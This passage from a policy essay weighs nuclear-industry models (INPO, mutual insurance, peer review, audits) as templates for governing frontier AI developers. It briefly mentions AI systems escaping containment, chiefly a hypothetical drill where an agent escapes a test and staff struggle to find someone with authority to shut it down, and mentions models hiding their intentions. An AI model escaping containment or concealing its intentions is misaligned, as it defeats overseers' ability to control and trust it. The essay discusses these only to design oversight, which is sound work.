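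Trout also asks whether developers could pay for a $20 billion disaster themselves. He chose that figure because it is about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, while several startups might have gone bankrupt. Startups' finances change too quickly for this assessment to stay accurate. Trout came to think the ability to pay matters less than the race, and he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

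Trout's remedy is a law requiring the few leading developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. A developer could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer, since the subsidiary would have little reason to challenge it. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

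The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like NEIL. If they refused, the government could make insurers create a joint pool, which would charge more. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and Trout thinks the government's backing would protect the members from antitrust claims over their safety practices. At the rates he heard, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, although a mutual returns any surplus to its members.

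Under this proposal, a developer could not leave the mutual without breaking the law, a constraint that SAFA lacks. But NEIL spreads its losses over many more companies than this mutual would. If the mutual had five equal members, a single $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. That would give them a strong reason to watch each other, but also to dispute claims.

Trout also points out that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore limit its losses by keeping the industry's normal level of care low. Such an insurer would help the worst companies catch up but might not push the best ones to improve. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not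 fund his research.

### Standards of good practice

INPO wrote its performance objectives after it was founded, so AI developers don't need a complete set of standards before they start a similar body. But INPO could draw on more than twenty years of experience running reactors, while much of the research on controlling AI systems is only a few years old.

Developers also can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that models can show unexpected abilities after release and so cause unforeseen kinds of incident. One author in Hatz's review recommends deciding beforehand which events companies must report. That would prevent some arguments, but the list would need a general category for unexpected events.

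In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law. It distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its own safety framework and checking whether that framework is good enough. Outside evaluators can already check whether a company follows its framework if the company gives them access. Checking whether the framework is good enough requires a common standard, and ARI complains that developers can currently change their commitments whenever they like. Under its plan, the government would set minimum standards and could not later accept a lower level of safety.

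An AI equivalent of INPO could start with security and containment, where developers can borrow from established computer security practice. The incidents of 2026 also gave them a reason to compare how they isolate agents during tests. Developers would find it much harder to agree on how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

### A regulator that can act

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues thought self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for the most capable models, but they expected it to help build what formal regulation would need. Bhardwaj similarly argues from nuclear history that private coordination works only alongside transparency, verification and public authority.

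Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the US government no longer seems able to intervene credibly, whoever is president. ARI, however, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, the government has more influence than Victor suggests. But companies can't prepare for criteria they don't know, and a peer review body can't tell them how to meet those criteria. The NRC had published its rules and had the legal power to close plants, so INPO's members knew fairly well what they wanted to avoid.

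Trout also warns that the government might rescue a developer after a disaster when it should impose a penalty, because administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security.

ARI wants permanent government examiners, modelled on those who supervise the largest banks. In an emergency, officials could immediately halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Private evaluators might later take over some routine work, but the government would always do some of the examinations itself. This would reduce the risk of the government losing its own expertise, a risk the NRC took with training.

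### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

INPO began with US utilities, and WANO later extended peer review to other countries. Victor suggests that AI developers do the same, starting with a few large companies working in the United States. He notes that only the United States and China now dominate the field, but warns that waiting could make regulation harder as new companies appear.

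Starting oversight in one country leaves its developers worried that foreign rivals will overtake them. One answer is to control access to advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train the best models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments check training runs and data centres, and perhaps refuse chips to companies that break the rules. An international agency would monitor the national systems. The paper acknowledges that countries took decades to build the equivalent system for nuclear energy.

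The researchers in Hatz's review disagree about whether this would work. One thinks verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Helping a foreign rival with safety can also reveal sensitive information, as American experts found when they considered sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and China.

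Open-weight models have no close nuclear equivalent. A peer review team could examine the developer before release, but afterwards anyone could copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it elsewhere. Nobody could make all these users accept inspection. SAFA's organisers reportedly expected to leave many open-weight developers out of the first evaluations. That would make starting easier but leave a large gap in coverage. Voluntary bodies can miss newcomers even in industries without open-weight models. INPO, for example, has missed several reactor startups.

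### An INPO-style visit to an AI company

A peer review body might send twenty people to a frontier developer for two weeks. INPO would fill many of those places with experienced staff from other operators. AI companies would probably resist lending staff this way. Victor expects few of them to part with key employees or risk their trade secrets, so he would instead hire some of the many engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to keep them interested.

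*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would go further and require a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. INPO does almost the opposite when it borrows an operator's employee and then sends them back. A waiting period makes auditors more independent, but in AI their knowledge could be out of date before the period ends.

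A mixed team might work best. Permanent staff would lead it and examine the most sensitive material. A few people on loan from other developers would examine areas where the companies compete less, such as how staff respond to alarms. They would know what a tired engineer is likely to overlook at night.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to models' inner workings, training methods, the allocation of computing power, management records and staff. An INPO-style team would also want to watch people work:

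| What the team would examine | What it could learn | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A drill in which an agent escapes from a test | Who notices, and who may stop the system | The drill could reveal security weaknesses |
| Tests of an unreleased model | Whether testers have enough time and access | Rivals could learn how capable the model is |
| Records of computing power | Whether safety teams get what the company promised | The records show research priorities |
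| A meeting about a release | Whether anyone can delay it | Rivals could learn the launch date |
| Private interviews | Whether staff have stopped reporting problems | Managers may guess who complained |

In the drill, for example, an evaluator might see a junior engineer spot the escape within five minutes, then spend forty minutes looking for someone with the authority to shut the agent down. The company's written procedure could be otherwise sound but fail because its author assumed a manager would be awake. The team could describe this weakness to other developers without revealing anything about how the model works.

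Trade secrets are easier to protect in some areas than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might also summarise documents that the company can't share directly. But a summary can leave out a detail that an experienced person would notice, and the team would have to trust the system that wrote it.

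Companies could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an opinion piece from a pilot's point of view, warns against treating commercial inconvenience as a safety reason for withholding information. Aviation's incident reporting system keeps individual reports confidential but opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. A similar reporting system for AI could publish the lesson about night-time authority without naming the company.

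Antitrust law creates a different problem, because even information that a company is happy to share can help rivals coordinate. Developers can probably compare ways of containing agents without much legal risk if they leave out prices and product plans. The risk would be greater if they exchanged launch dates or jointly decided to delay their next models. Bhardwaj accepts that industry-led safety work can turn into cartel behaviour. The permanent staff could reduce the danger by removing dates and commercial plans from the findings before other developers saw them.

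After the visit, the team might rate the company from 1 to 5, as INPO does. In AI, a competitor could win customers by leaking a rival's bad rating, so the borrowed experts should probably have no say in the ratings and should not see them. Showing everyone's results to all the chief executives, as INPO does, would be risky at first. It would be safer to send each company's results to its own board. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards full reports from the start, and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom also supports this.

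A low rating could lead to a follow-up visit or a higher insurance premium, and a serious unresolved problem could go to a regulator. But a good rating would not prove that the company had told the truth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and recommend the lowest as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they don't yet have the methods for the top two. INPO has never been able to rule out such deception either. Philadelphia Electric, for example, at first withheld its interview records from INPO.

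### The difference in pace

INPO opened quickly but took about eight years to gain real force. It warned about the managers at Peach Bottom twenty-seven months before the plant's shutdown. An AI developer that released a major model every four months would release six in that time.

Brundage and colleagues say an audit of a model can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine management and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes fastest. INPO now follows plants between visits in a similar way.

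A company's habits probably change more slowly than its models. If managers ignored warnings about the last model, they may well ignore them about the next one, so it would still be useful to examine supervision and attitudes, as INPO does. Parts of the system could also start quickly, as METR's evaluators did at Anthropic. ARI wants developers to report major changes in how they automate AI research, and to do so within four business days, which is slightly shorter than INPO's deadline for urgent events.

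Trust is harder to build quickly. Utility executives took years to accept INPO's more forceful methods, even though their companies weren't competing for customers. In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor points out that INPO's peer reviews were informal and non-binding at first. AI developers could start the same way, but they may not have eight years to strengthen the arrangement.

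Another option is to slow the companies down. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants model releases to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". This would give inspectors more time, but a developer that waits alone can lose customers to faster competitors.

### Whether 2026 was AI's Three Mile Island

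The Three Mile Island accident did little physical harm to the public, but it destroyed an expensive reactor and frightened people across the country. Bhardwaj writes that support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Some of that decline may have come before the accident, but the industry had good reason to worry.

The AI incidents of 2026 also alarmed people and prompted companies to plan SAFA, admit evaluators and sign the White House Accord. But much of the harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and no developer lost anything comparable to a reactor. Victor thinks that probably none of the incidents so far is enough to inspire serious self-regulation. As of December, the leading companies still disagreed about whether they needed a common body, which supports his view.

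Whether a worse incident would bring AI developers together probably depends on its cause. Cooperation seems most likely if a leading developer lost control of its system and suffered serious harm as a result, and its rivals found the same weakness in their systems. If criminals used an open-weight model, developers of closed models could blame open models and demand restrictions on them. If the cause remained unclear, each company could claim that its systems were different, much as the American Petroleum Institute refused to judge the whole industry by one oil spill.

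If many people died, the government would probably take control before the companies had organised themselves. It might use emergency powers like those ARI proposes, or move the largest training runs into secure facilities under a US-led public-private partnership, as the 2025 proposal for an international agency suggests. Government control could stop the most reckless company, but it would also make the government a developer with its own reasons to hurry.

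A disaster could also lead to very little. Hatz's review describes how, in the years around the first atomic bombs, governments seriously considered giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The United States presented such a plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Competitors could raise the same objection to a proposal written by three leading AI developers.

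The utilities were better prepared than AI developers are, because they were already planning INPO when the Kemeny commission reported. AI developers could respond as quickly to an accident only if they had already agreed on who could inspect them and what the inspectors could see.
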